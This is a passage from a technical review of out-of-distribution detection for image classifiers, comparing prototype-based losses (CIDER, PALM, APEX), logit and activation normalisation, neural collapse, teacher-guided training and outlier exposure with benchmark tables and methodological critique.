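| Loss | Between prototypes | Image to own prototype | Extra angle for outliers | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° | 37.9% |
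| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° | 14.6% |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° | 13.0% |

CIDER's prototypes came within nine degrees of the maximum separation for ten classes. They were 12 degrees further apart than with the supervised contrastive loss, but detection improved little. FPR95 fell by 1.6 points, while AUROC slightly worsened, from 97.4% to 97.3%. The angles also don't fit the idea that outliers lie between two classes. With CIDER, a typical outlier was about 21° + 43° = 64° from its nearest prototype, whereas a point halfway between two prototypes would be only 44° from each.

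CIDER gained more on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34. It cut FPR95 from 60.2% to 46.9% with the nearest-neighbour score, and from 67.2% to 44.4% with the Mahalanobis distance. Training used the same batch size, learning rate and length for both losses, which is good evidence that the change of loss caused the gain. However, half of the gain with the nearest-neighbour score came from one outlier set, the LSUN scenes.

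The measured benefit of the dispersion loss depends even more on LSUN. Adding this loss to the compactness loss raised the average AUROC from 85.7% to 87.7%, which Ming and colleagues take as evidence that dispersion is crucial. On LSUN, AUROC rose from 85.8% to 96.3%. On the other four sets, the average fell from 85.7% to 85.5%, with a six-point drop on Places365.

### The claimed link between dispersion and false positives

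In *Provable discriminative hyperspherical embedding for out-of-distribution detection*, Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025) present a proof that dispersion between classes is fundamental to reducing the false positive rate on outliers. Their method spreads the prototypes as far apart as possible before training starts, so that training can't get stuck in a poorer arrangement. A contrastive loss then pulls images towards their prototypes. They report an FPR95 on CIFAR-100 5.37 points lower than state-of-the-art methods, with more than double the computational efficiency. The comparison is with other specialised methods, so it doesn't measure a gain over cross-entropy.

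Any proof that dispersion reduces false positives needs an assumption about where outliers land. Suppose a detector accepts everything within 30° of a prototype, and outliers are spread evenly over the sphere. If the accepted regions don't overlap, moving the prototypes farther apart leaves the total accepted area unchanged, so the detector accepts just as many outliers. If the regions do overlap, moving them apart increases that area, so the detector accepts more outliers. Dispersion reduces false positives when outliers gather between the known classes, as Ming and colleagues assume, but it can't help with outliers that land exactly on a known prototype.

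### Why one prototype may be too few

A single class can include several kinds of image. Suppose half of the cat images lie at 0° on a circle and half at 80°. A single prototype would lie at 40°, so every cat image would be 40° away from it, while an outlier at 40° would match it exactly. With one prototype per group, each cat image matches its group's prototype, and the outlier is 40° from both. A strong enough compactness loss could pull the two groups together, but only by discarding the features that distinguish them.

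Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore give each class six prototypes. In their method, PALM, the density of class k is a weighted sum of von Mises-Fisher distributions:

p(u) = C(κ) × sum over j of w(j) exp(κ m(k, j)·u)

For every batch, PALM computes new weights w(j) that favour the prototypes most similar to each image. It requires the prototypes of a class to receive equal shares of that class's images, since otherwise one prototype might receive them all. It then keeps the five largest weights for each image and uses them to update the prototypes by a slow moving average.

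The main loss is the negative log probability of the correct class, as in CIDER, but with these sums in place of single terms. Another loss pushes prototypes of different classes apart and pulls those of the same class together. Pulling a class's prototypes together works partly against the purpose of having several, because six identical prototypes are no better than one. Even so, removing this loss raised the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 28.0% to 33.8%.

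Lu and colleagues also retrained CIDER. With the nearest-neighbour score, it reached an FPR95 of 40.9%, compared with 30.2% for PALM. PALM's use of several prototypes probably explains much of the gap, since it did worse with only one. Weaker weight decay may also have helped PALM keep useful information, since its weight decay was a hundredth of that in CIDER's original recipe.

PALM's results vary with the temperature τ and between runs. FPR95 was 28.0% at τ = 0.1 but 49.7% at 0.05 and 52.9% at 0.2. Lu and colleagues compared these settings on the test outliers, so the 28.0% figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Over three runs, FPR95 averaged 31.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. On CIFAR-10, PALM had a higher FPR95 than CIDER (15.0% vs. 13.0%) but a slightly better AUROC.

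A version of PALM trained on CIFAR-100 without class labels had an FPR95 of 43.4%, close to CIDER's result with labels. This supports the argument that comparing individual images preserves useful features, and suggests that much of these methods' success doesn't depend on how they arrange the labelled classes.

### Choosing the number of prototypes

Six prototypes may be too many for apples and too few for a more varied class. In February 2026, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed APEX, which chooses the number separately for each class before training. It computes features of the training images with a pretrained DINOv2 network, fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components to each class, and keeps the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

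BIC = N ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

N is the number of free parameters in the mixture, n is the number of images in the class, and L is the likelihood of their features under the fitted mixture. The term N ln(n) penalises extra components. If an extra component needs ten parameters and the class has 500 images, the penalty rises by 10 × ln(500) = 62, so the component is worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 31. The number of components chosen depends heavily on their shape, because a full covariance matrix for hundreds of features has tens of thousands of parameters.

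Peng and colleagues argue that using a fixed number of prototypes per class makes prototypes of different classes collide. In their own PALM network, 55 of the 600 prototypes had a cosine above 0.99 with a prototype of another class, or were within about 8° of it. The collisions involved similar classes, such as leopards and tigers, or roses and tulips. With adaptive numbers, no prototypes collided by this measure, but the closest pair was still only about 9° apart.

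A control experiment casts doubt on the explanation. Peng and colleagues kept the same set of prototype counts but assigned them to the wrong classes at random. FPR95 was 30.8%, compared with 30.1% for the correct assignment and 33.4% for six prototypes in every class. They call the correct assignment "the cornerstone of APM's success", where APM is the part of APEX that sets the counts, but the 0.7-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.3 points between their runs. Varying the count across classes may help, but matching it to each class made no clear difference.

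APEX also changes the detection score. During training it records two properties of each prototype: its average cosine with the images assigned to it, and its distance from the nearest prototype of another class. It adds them to get a quality Q, combines the qualities within each class into a confidence, and divides the Mahalanobis distance by a number that rises with it:

S = min over k of d(k) / [1 + α Conf(k)]

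Conf(k) = t log [sum over j of exp(Q(k, j)/t)]

Here t is another temperature, α is 0.5, and a low S marks the input as familiar. If an input has a squared distance of 100 from each of two classes, with confidences of 1.6 and 0.8, the calibrated distances are 56 and 71. An input can therefore be farther from a class with good prototypes and still count as familiar. The same is true of a class with many prototypes, because the confidence grows with the number of terms in the sum.

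The new score lowered FPR95 from 30.1% to 29.3%, a drop again smaller than the variation between runs. Applied to CIDER, it lowered FPR95 from 47.0% to 43.4%. But there it replaced a nearest-neighbour score, and Ming and colleagues had already reached 44.4% with an ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Most of the improvement could therefore come from switching to the Mahalanobis distance rather than from calibrating it.

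### Gains over cross-entropy

The table brings together results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over the same five outlier sets as before.

| Training | Epochs | Detection score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 200 | MSP | 83.6% | 75.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 200 | Energy | 70.7% | 82.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 200 | Mahalanobis | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| Supervised contrastive (SSD+) | 500 | Mahalanobis | 67.2% | 85.9% |
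| Supervised contrastive | 500 | KNN | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| CIDER | 500 | KNN | 46.9% | 87.7% |
| PALM | 500 | Mahalanobis | 28.0% | 93.8% |
| APEX | 500 | Calibrated Mahalanobis | 29.3% | 92.9% |

When networks are scored with the Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 is 13 points lower with the supervised contrastive loss than with cross-entropy, 36 points lower with CIDER (at 44.4%), and 52 points lower with PALM. APEX cannot be compared in this way because nobody applied its calibrated score to a cross-entropy network.

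The contrastive networks trained for two and a half times as many epochs as the cross-entropy networks and saw two views of each image per epoch. By Lu and colleagues' timings, PALM's full training takes about four times as long as the cross-entropy network's. On CIFAR-10, where cross-entropy had only 100 epochs, the difference in training length was even larger. The contrastive recipe also used batches of 512 and a higher learning rate. The CIDER and PALM papers don't report a batch size or augmentations for cross-entropy. The APEX paper lists the same cross-entropy figures as the PALM paper, so they presumably come from there.

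It isn't clear how much of the gain a longer cross-entropy run would recover. CIDER was only 0.8 points more accurate than the baseline, so the baseline wasn't badly trained as a classifier. But accuracy can level off while the activations keep changing, and label smoothing shows that a small change to cross-entropy can greatly affect a Gaussian score.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the researchers fine-tuned the last block of a pretrained ResNet-50 for ten epochs with each loss, but they didn't report a cross-entropy baseline. The supervised contrastive loss with the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 32.4%, the same as APEX and lower than PALM (33.2%) and CIDER (37.5%). The three newer losses had better AUROC, but only by 0.5 to 1.7 points.

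Results are less favourable on the OpenOOD benchmark than on the five outlier sets. The next table shows the AUROC values that Lu and colleagues list, with near-OOD images before the slash and far-OOD images after it.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% |
| Cross-entropy, KNN | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% |
| CIDER | 90.7% / 94.7% | 73.1% / 80.5% |
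| PALM | 93.0% / 98.1% | 76.9% / 93.0% |

PALM was clearly better on far-OOD images, but on CIFAR-100 both methods did worse than plain MSP on near-OOD images. CIDER also did worse than cross-entropy with a nearest-neighbour score on both near- and far-OOD images. Lu and colleagues found the same weakness with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, which comes from the same source collection, MSP had the highest AUROC of the six methods, 76.3%, while PALM had 72.3%. The large gains from these losses therefore come mostly on outliers that differ from the training images in more than the object shown.

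## Constraining activation norms and class collapse

If a classifier divides its logits or activations by their length before computing the cross-entropy loss, making those vectors longer doesn't lower the loss, just as in a contrastive network.

### LogitNorm

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, normalise the logits. If ‖ℓ‖ is the length of the vector of all K logits, the LogitNorm loss is

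L = −log [exp(ℓ(y)/(τ‖ℓ‖)) / sum over k of exp(ℓ(k)/(τ‖ℓ‖))]

The temperature τ is a constant, set to 0.04 on CIFAR-10. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number also multiplies ‖ℓ‖ by that number, so the loss stays the same. Training can lower the loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector.

In the earlier example, tripling the cat picture's logits of (2, −2) cut its cross-entropy loss almost to zero. LogitNorm normalizes both the original and the tripled logits to (0.71, −0.71). With τ = 0.5, both then give "cat" a probability of 0.944, for a loss of 0.057.

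Fixing the length also keeps the loss above zero. Wei and colleagues prove a lower bound of log [1 + (K − 1) exp(−2/τ)], which is 0.80 for ten classes and τ = 1. The actual minimum is higher, at 1.42, because the largest entry of a unit vector can exceed all the others by at most √(K/(K − 1)), or 1.05 for ten classes. With τ = 0.04 the minimum is practically zero, so a small temperature lets the network fit its training data.

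At test time, Wei and colleagues compute MSP from the unnormalised logits, so the score depends on the length of the logits even though the training loss didn't. The table gives average logit lengths for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and FPR95 averaged over six outlier sets.

| Training | Logit length, CIFAR-10 | Logit length, house numbers | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
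| Cross-entropy with a penalty on ‖ℓ‖ | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

The penalty made the logits almost as short as LogitNorm did, but detection got worse, so short logits alone don't help. LogitNorm helps because it made the logits for images of house numbers a third as long as those for familiar images, compared with 85% as long under cross-entropy.

LogitNorm helps much less when the score is energy, which is a better score than MSP. With energy, it lowered FPR95 from 26.8% to 19.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.9% to 65.5% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, scoring an ordinary network by energy therefore gives most of the improvement that LogitNorm brings to MSP. LogitNorm hardly changed accuracy, but it made softmax confidence far too low. Before Wei and colleagues rescaled the logits, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67 percentage points,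 compared with 3 for cross-entropy.

### T2FNorm

Dividing by ‖ℓ‖ also cancels the scale of the last layer's weights, if we ignore the biases. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, in *T2FNorm*, found that LogitNorm left these weights small and similar to one another. They argue that such weights let irrelevant activations influence the prediction. Their method normalises the activations instead:

1. During training, replace z with z/(τ‖z‖), where τ = 0.1, so that every vector has length 10. Then apply the last layer and cross-entropy.
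2. To classify a test image, do the same.
3. To decide whether the image is OOD, skip the division by ‖z‖ and compute the score from z/τ.

This removes the incentive to lengthen the activations, but larger weights in the last layer can still lower the loss.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average activation length was 0.90 for ID images and 0.15 for outliers, compared with 6.16 and 5.43 under ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose the cat-dog network, with class weights of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), gives a cat activations of (0.9, 0) and an aeroplane (0.15, 0). Normalising turns both into (10, 0), so both get a "cat" probability of almost 1. Multiplying the activations by 10 without normalising them gives (9, 0) and (1.5, 0), and the aeroplane's "cat" probability falls to 0.95.

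Regmi and colleagues tested this step. Normalising at scoring time raised the ResNet-18's average FPR95 from 19.7% to 48.7%, close to the 53.4% of an ordinary network. This is strong evidence that most of the benefit comes from the length of the activations. The next table gives FPR95 averaged over three architectures.

| Training | CIFAR-10, MSP / energy | CIFAR-100, MSP / energy |
|---|---|---|
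| Cross-entropy | 51.9% / 34.5% | 79.4% / 75.0% |
| LogitNorm | 22.9% / 55.3% | 67.6% / 68.5% |
| T2FNorm | 21.0% / 20.1% | 65.1% / 63.0% |

T2FNorm beats LogitNorm most clearly with the energy score on CIFAR-10, but that comparison may be unfair. Wei and colleagues divided the logits by 0.1 before computing energy, while Regmi and colleagues treat energy as a score with no hyperparameters. When the logit vector is very short, the log-sum-exp is close to log K plus the average logit, so it hardly reflects the largest logit. Multiplying the logits by ten restores the largest logit's influence on the score.

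### Why outliers get shorter activations

Neither loss requires outliers to have shorter vectors, but *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) suggests why they do. If a loss doesn't depend on the length of z, its gradient is at right angles to z, and a step at right angles makes a vector longer. For example, a vector of length 3 that moves 4 units sideways ends up with length 5. The paper argues that the vectors of images with common features go through many such steps, because training keeps updating the weights those features use. An unfamiliar image has fewer of these features, so its vector stays short.

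The argument is only approximate. Training updates weights that affect many images at once, so no image's activations move exactly at right angles. Weight decay also counteracts the growth. Haas and colleagues found that the longest activations among CIFAR-10 training images had also changed most during training. But a vector that grows to length 40 has to change more than one that stays below 10, so this result would be likely whatever caused the growth. Haas and colleagues leave the causal mechanism to future work.

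Regmi and colleagues say instead that ID activations settle near the surface of a sphere, while outliers stay well inside it because they lack the relevant features. Their point about missing features is plausible, but the loss doesn't favour any particular activation length, and some images in the networks of Haas and colleagues had lengths above 40. The ratio between ID and outlier lengths is more informative than either length alone.

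Haas and colleagues use the length ‖z‖ itself as the score. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, normalising during training raised the AUROC from 77.8% to 97.4% on house numbers and from 81.0% to 88.7% on CIFAR-100. The normalised network trained for 60 epochs and the ordinary one for 350. But length is a poor score for an ordinary network, so the baseline is weak. On the near-OOD sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the normalised network averaged 89.9%, while OpenOOD's cross-entropy ResNet-18 averaged 88.0% with MSP. This comparison is rough because the training recipes differ, but it suggests that the near-OOD gain over MSP is much smaller than the gain over the paper's own baseline.

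### What collapse does to the gap between classes and outliers

Normalisation affects neural collapse, in which each class shrinks towards a single point. Some researchers think collapse helps detection, since tight classes leave more room for outliers. Others think it hurts, because the network discards variation that could have helped identify an unfamiliar image.

Class collapse can make outliers easier or harder to detect. Suppose that, in one direction, a class and a group of outliers each have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 2 apart. Ranking inputs along that direction gives an AUROC of 0.92. If training halves both standard deviations and leaves the distance at 2, the AUROC rises to 0.998. If the same training also shrinks the distance to 0.5, the AUROC falls to 0.76. Measures of neural collapse are computed only from the known classes, so they can't distinguish these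 cases.

*NECO* (2023) reports that as training proceeds, outliers' activations become increasingly orthogonal to the directions the known classes occupy. If so, collapse is useful, because a detector can flag inputs whose activations lie mostly outside those directions. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* also builds a detector on this geometry, using the finding that suitably centred ID clusters line up with the class weights.

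*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, by contrast, identifies a collapse of the activations in networks trained with LogitNorm and adds a term based on distances in activation space to counter it.

### The same authors on both sides

Papers that favour collapse often cite *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022), which normalised the activations of ResNets and measured detection on the benchmark from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. With normalisation, detection was comparable or better after a small fraction of the training time, and the worst results across random starts improved substantially. Neural collapse also appeared earlier in training.

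Normalisation changed both collapse and detection in the experiment by Haas and colleagues, so collapse could have caused the change in detection or been only a side effect. They say they don't regard collapse as the sole mechanism. *NECO* cites this work as showing that collapsed models detect outliers better, which is more than the experiment establishes.

Their 2023 follow-up describes collapse under cross-entropy as a problem. Collapse gives the class means equal lengths, and Haas and colleagues argue that a network achieves this by producing activations of similar length for any input. In their ordinary networks, the activations for CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, random noise and scrambled images had similar average lengths. When they trained with normalisation, the activations for CIFAR-10 images were much longer and more varied than the rest.

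The two papers conflict less than the citations suggest, because neural collapse involves both the directions and the lengths of feature vectors. Normalised training can make the directions within each class converge sooner while leaving the lengths free to vary, and a detector could benefit from both effects.

### Collapse across the layers of one network

Harun and colleagues give the most direct evidence that collapse is associated with better detection. They trained a VGG17, an older convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes and measured collapse at different layers with NC1, the spread within classes relative to the spread between class means. A low NC1 means strong collapse.

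They also measured two errors at each layer. The detection error is the FPR95 of the energy score. The transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on the layer's activations to recognise the outlier datasets' own classes. Across layers and four outlier datasets, NC1 correlated positively with detection error (R = 0.77) and negatively with transfer error (R = −0.60). More collapsed layers thus detected outliers better but were less useful for learning new classes.

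The correlation is a reasonable guide for choosing which layer of this network to use for detection. It can't show that a training objective that causes more collapse will improve detection, because every layer came from the same training run. Later layers are more collapsed, but they also separate the known classes better, and that alone could improve the energy score. Harun and colleagues also rescaled the errors on each outlier set so that the best layer got 0 and the worst got 1, which means a two-point gap between those layers counts as much as a forty-point gap.

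### An entropy term and a frozen projector

Harun and colleagues design a network based on this trade-off. The encoder should keep activations varied for transfer, while a small network after it, the projector, should collapse them for detection. A learned linear layer then computes the logits from the projector's output.

To limit collapse in the encoder, they add a loss based on entropy, which falls without limit as every class shrinks to a point. They estimate it from distances between neighbours in a batch of N images:

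L(entropy) = −(1/N) × sum over n of log d(n)

Here d(n) is the distance from image n to its nearest neighbour, after scaling the encoder's activations to length 1. A distance of 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the sum and a distance of 0.1 contributes 2.30, so the loss pushes close neighbours apart, even when they belong to the same class. Harun and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.05 and add it to cross-entropy.

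The projector has two layers whose weights they fix before training, based on the matrix

√(D/(D − 1)) × (I − J/D)

where D is the layer's width, I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. Its columns form the evenly spread arrangement that class means reach under neural collapse. They also scale the projector's output to length 1. A square layer with these weights only subtracts the average activation from every entry and rescales the result slightly. It can't collapse a class by itself, so the collapse must come from how the rest of the network trains around it.

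The table compares the full method with ordinary networks, with results averaged over eight outlier datasets. NC1 and FPR95 come from the projector if the network has one, and transfer error comes from the encoder.

| Network | NC1 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, ordinary | 0.77 | 94.9% | 49.5% |
| VGG17, full method | 0.39 | 65.1% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.11 | 97.4% | 49.4% |
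| ResNet-18, full method | 0.34 | 69.7% | 47.7% |
| Small vision transformer, ordinary | 2.47 | 90.2% | 52.7% |
| Small vision transformer, full method | 2.75 | 83.2% | 52.6% |

The method greatly improved detection on the two convolutional networks, but their baselines did no better than random guessing. The paper doesn't report MSP or a distance score, either of which might have worked better on the same networks. The vision transformer doesn't fit the explanation, since the method improved its detection while making it slightly less collapsed.

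Several outlier sets also overlap with the training classes. ImageNet-100 includes Chihuahuas, boxers and tabby cats. Oxford Pets contains the same two dog breeds, STL-10 contains cats and dogs, and ImageNet-R consists of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. The evaluation therefore counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts a photograph of a Chihuahua.

### Comparing separately trained networks

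Harun and colleagues also trained VGG17 networks, changing one part of the method at a time. Comparing these networks comes closer than comparing layers to testing whether training for more collapse improves detection.

Some of the results support the view that a more collapsed projector improves detection. Training the projector's weights instead of fixing them raised NC1 from 0.39 to 0.50 and FPR95 from 65.1% to 74.0%. Omitting the final normalisation raised them to 0.58 and 68.9%. But five other versions had a more collapsed projector than the full method and were still worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. For example, removing the entropy term lowered NC1 to 0.26 but raised FPR95 to 67.5%. Freezing the last classification layer in the same evenly spread arrangement lowered NC1 to 0.09 but raised FPR95 to 69.5%.

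Across the ten versions with a projector, the correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is 0.07. Including the ordinary VGG17 raises it to 0.55, so that relationship depends almost entirely on one network. This is decent evidence that the amount of collapse doesn't predict detection well among networks with similar designs.

Harun and colleagues also replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which doesn't use statistics from other images. In their ablations, this change reduced transfer error more than the entropy term did. The error was 41.9% with both changes, 52.0% with batch normalisation instead of group normalisation, and 44.6% without the entropy term.

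*Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses collapse, as the basis for an added loss when fine-tuning a network with example outliers. According to Harun and colleagues, this loss makes outlier activations orthogonal to those of the known classes.

### Does the kind of outlier explain the dispute?

With the frozen classification layer, the results can depend a lot on the outliers. The table gives FPR95 for six of the eight sets.

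| Outliers | Full method, NC1 = 0.39 | Frozen classification layer, NC1 = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 48.2% | 26.5% |
| STL-10 | 69.8% | 63.6% |
| NINCO | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| Oxford Pets | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Flowers | 42.4% | 73.0% |

The more collapsed network was much better at rejecting CIFAR-100 images, which are blurry when enlarged to the size of ImageNet photographs. It was much worse on pets, which differ from the training classes mainly in details such as breed. This fits the idea that collapse helps with far-OOD images and hurts with near-OOD ones. The flower results fit less well, since ImageNet-100 has few classes similar to flowers. Freezing the layer also changed more than the degree of collapse, so we can't attribute the differences in the table to collapse alone.

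Narrow datasets can show the opposite pattern. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on one, it became better at rejecting unseen classes from the same domain but worse at rejecting images from other domains. An outlier's distance from the training classes therefore matters less than whether it differs from them in the features needed to tell those classes apart.

The two sides also use different scores. The 2022 work by Haas and colleagues concerns a benchmark based on Gaussian densities, their follow-up scores images by activation length, and Harun and colleagues use energy. Collapse that removes variation in activation length would make the length score useless but wouldn't affect a detector that compares directions.

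## Training with pretrained models or example outliers

Labels for cats and dogs contain no information about aeroplanes, so whether a network trained only on them keeps the features that would identify an aeroplane depends partly on luck. Normalising activations or controlling collapse only changes how the network arranges what it has learned from the known classes. Some training objectives add the missing information, either from a network pretrained on a much wider range of images or from example outliers.

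### Teacher-guided training

In March 2026, in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues proposed teacher-guided training for classifiers whose training images all come from one domain. The classifier, or student, learns from labels as usual. It also learns to predict part of what a pretrained DINOv2 network, the teacher, computes for the same picture. The teacher's weights stay fixed throughout. The method works as follows:

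1. Run the training images through the teacher to get its activations u(x), and compute their overall mean and the mean of each class.
2. Subtract the overall mean from u(x), then remove the part that lies along the directions separating the class means. What remains is the target v(x).
3. Add a small network h that predicts v(x) from the student's activations z.
4. Train the student and h together to minimise L = −log p(y) + λ[1 − cos(h(z), v(x))], with λ = 1.
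5. Discard the teacher and h, and apply any post-hoc detector to the student.

Suppose the teacher has two activations, with class means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Two pictures of the first class have teacher activations of (1.2, 0.5) and (0.9, −0.5), so their targets are (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). If the student gave both pictures the same z, h would make the same prediction for both, and their added losses would sum to 2 whatever that prediction was. The student can lower this sum only by keeping a difference between the pictures that classification doesn't need, so the added term works against neural collapse.

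Subtracting the overall mean removes whatever the teacher computes identically for every training image, although Yang and colleagues describe the target as information about the domain. With tissue slides, the target reflects how slides of one class differ from each other, perhaps in their stain, rather than what all slides have in common. A student that learns these differences will probably also respond differently to a handwritten digit than to a slide, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

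They tested the method on the eight narrow datasets where they had measured compression. The table gives average FPR95 for images from other domains before the slash and for unseen classes from the same domain after it. Here FPR95 is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers.

| Detector | ResNet-50, cross-entropy | ResNet-50, with teacher | DINOv2, cross-entropy | DINOv2, with teacher |
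|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.3% / 73.0% | 42.2% / 66.7% | 52.5% / 73.0% | 44.4% / 66.2% |
| Energy | 52.7% / 73.9% | 41.7% / 67.5% | 47.7% / 70.7% | 38.9% / 65.3% |
| KNN | 35.0% / 70.3% | 22.7% / 68.4% | 31.9% / 66.9% | 30.0% / 66.0% |
| ViM | 26.4% / 70.1% | 15.7% / 60.7% | 22.6% / 64.1% | 22.2% / 59.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% / 70.1% | 13.9% / 59.1% | 22.3% / 68.3% | 21.5% / 64.2% |

Every average improved, but unseen classes from the same domain remain very hard to detect. Yang and colleagues call that problem largely unsolved.

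The teacher helped less when the student was also a DINOv2 network, at least with the distance scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a student starts out too similar to the teacher to learn much from it. That doesn't explain why MSP and energy improved by 8 to 9 points on other domains, nearly as much as with the ResNet-50.

The teacher alone, without fine-tuning, had an FPR95 of 1.1% on other domains with the Mahalanobis distance, so guiding the ResNet-50 closed about half of the gap between the two networks. Running the pretrained network at test time, as the domain filter does, uses more of its information but requires a second forward pass.

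Classification accuracy didn't fall on average. For the ResNet-50, it rose from 83.8% to 85.2% across the eight datasets, using the best of three runs for each. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 on food, and changed by less than 0.2 points on four datasets. It fell by 4.1 points on yoga poses, although the effective rank of their activations had risen from 4.5 to 47.0. Keeping more variation can evidently reduce accuracy when classes differ only in fine details.

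The main ablation varies only λ, so it does not test whether removing the class directions from the target works better than copying all of the teacher's activations.

### Does fine-tuning erase what pretraining supplied?

Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the narrow datasets made images from other domains harder to detect with the Mahalanobis distance, as it had with KNN. FPR95 rose from 1.1% to 22.3% on these images but fell from 81.2% to 68.3% on unseen classes.

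Fine-tuning can also worsen detection when the dataset is varied. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared six pretrained networks without fine-tuning, using ImageNet-1K as ID data. DINOv2 with KNN did best, averaging an FPR95 of 29.3% over four outlier sets. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K made detection worse on three of the four.

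Zhao and colleagues suggest that 1,000 classes require complicated decision boundaries, which are hard to learn from limited data. They therefore divide the classes into groups by meaning and appearance. Each group gets its own copy of the last transformer block, and a small router sends each image to one copy. They report large gains over their baselines, so the damage from fine-tuning seems to depend on how it is done.

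With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, fine-tuning greatly improved detection with the vision transformer Ren and colleagues tested, raising its AUROC to 94.4%. But fine-tuning may be unnecessary for this pair with newer pretrained networks. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 94.3% with a frozen DINOv3-L network and ReSCOPED, a detector that uses no class labels. The two results come from different networks and detectors, so fine-tuning DINOv3 might still improve its result.

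Fort and colleagues' 2021 study has been described in different ways. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* cites it as arguing that full fine-tuning is important for near-OOD detection, while Yang and colleagues cite it as finding that fine-tuning can reduce the advantage of pretrained features. Both could be right about different outliers, since on the narrow datasets fine-tuning helped with unseen classes and hurt with foreign images.

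Freezing the encoder and training only a new linear layer avoids the erosion because the pretrained activations don't change. They therefore remain poor at separating unseen classes within a narrow domain. On colon tissue, for example, the frozen DINOv2 network had an FPR95 of 100% for held-out tissue types.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed a more direct approach in 2018, which is to show the network example outliers during training. The loss for outlier exposure, as Li and colleagues write it, is ordinary cross-entropy on ID images plus a second term, averaged over auxiliary outliers x′:

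L(out) = −(α/K) × sum over k of log p(k | x′)

The constant α sets the weight of this term, which is smallest when all K classes get equal probability. If a cat-dog network gives an aeroplane logits of 3 and 0, the term is 1.55 with α = 1. It falls to 0.69 if the two logits are equal. The network can stay confident about cats while assigning equal probabilities to aeroplane images only if its encoder keeps features that distinguish cats from aeroplanes, which cross-entropy on cats and dogs alone doesn't require.

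Like cross-entropy, the outlier exposure term depends only on the differences between logits, so it does not constrain their overall level. MSP and entropy therefore suit outlier exposure better in principle than the energy score does.

With few classes, the uniform target can also make outliers hard to distinguish from unclear images of known classes. A cat-dog network can give 50% to each class both for an aeroplane and for a blurry picture of a cat or dog. With more classes, entropy can distinguish a tie between two classes from a uniform output across all of them.

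Outlier exposure works very well on small benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, from the University of Hong Kong and Oxford, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with 300,000 random images as auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure raised the maximum logit's average AUROC over six outlier sets from 94.4% to 98.6%. MSP and energy also reached 98.6%, so the arbitrary level of the logits did not hurt detection here. But when the researchers trained on some classes of Tiny ImageNet and tested with the others as outliers, outlier exposure lowered the AUROC from 81.3% to 80.2%.

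### Overlap between auxiliary and test outliers

The advantage mostly disappeared in larger tests. The next table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit for ResNet-50 networks. The first four rows are for unseen classes, using the harder split of each dataset, and the last two are for known classes whose appearance has changed. The auxiliary outliers came from Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC15M, a set of 15 million web photographs.

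| Test | Cross-entropy | Outlier exposure, Places | Outlier exposure, YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Bird species | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Car models | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft models | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |
| Corrupted ImageNet images | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| Artistic renditions of ImageNet classes | 86.7% | 80.5% | 82.0% |

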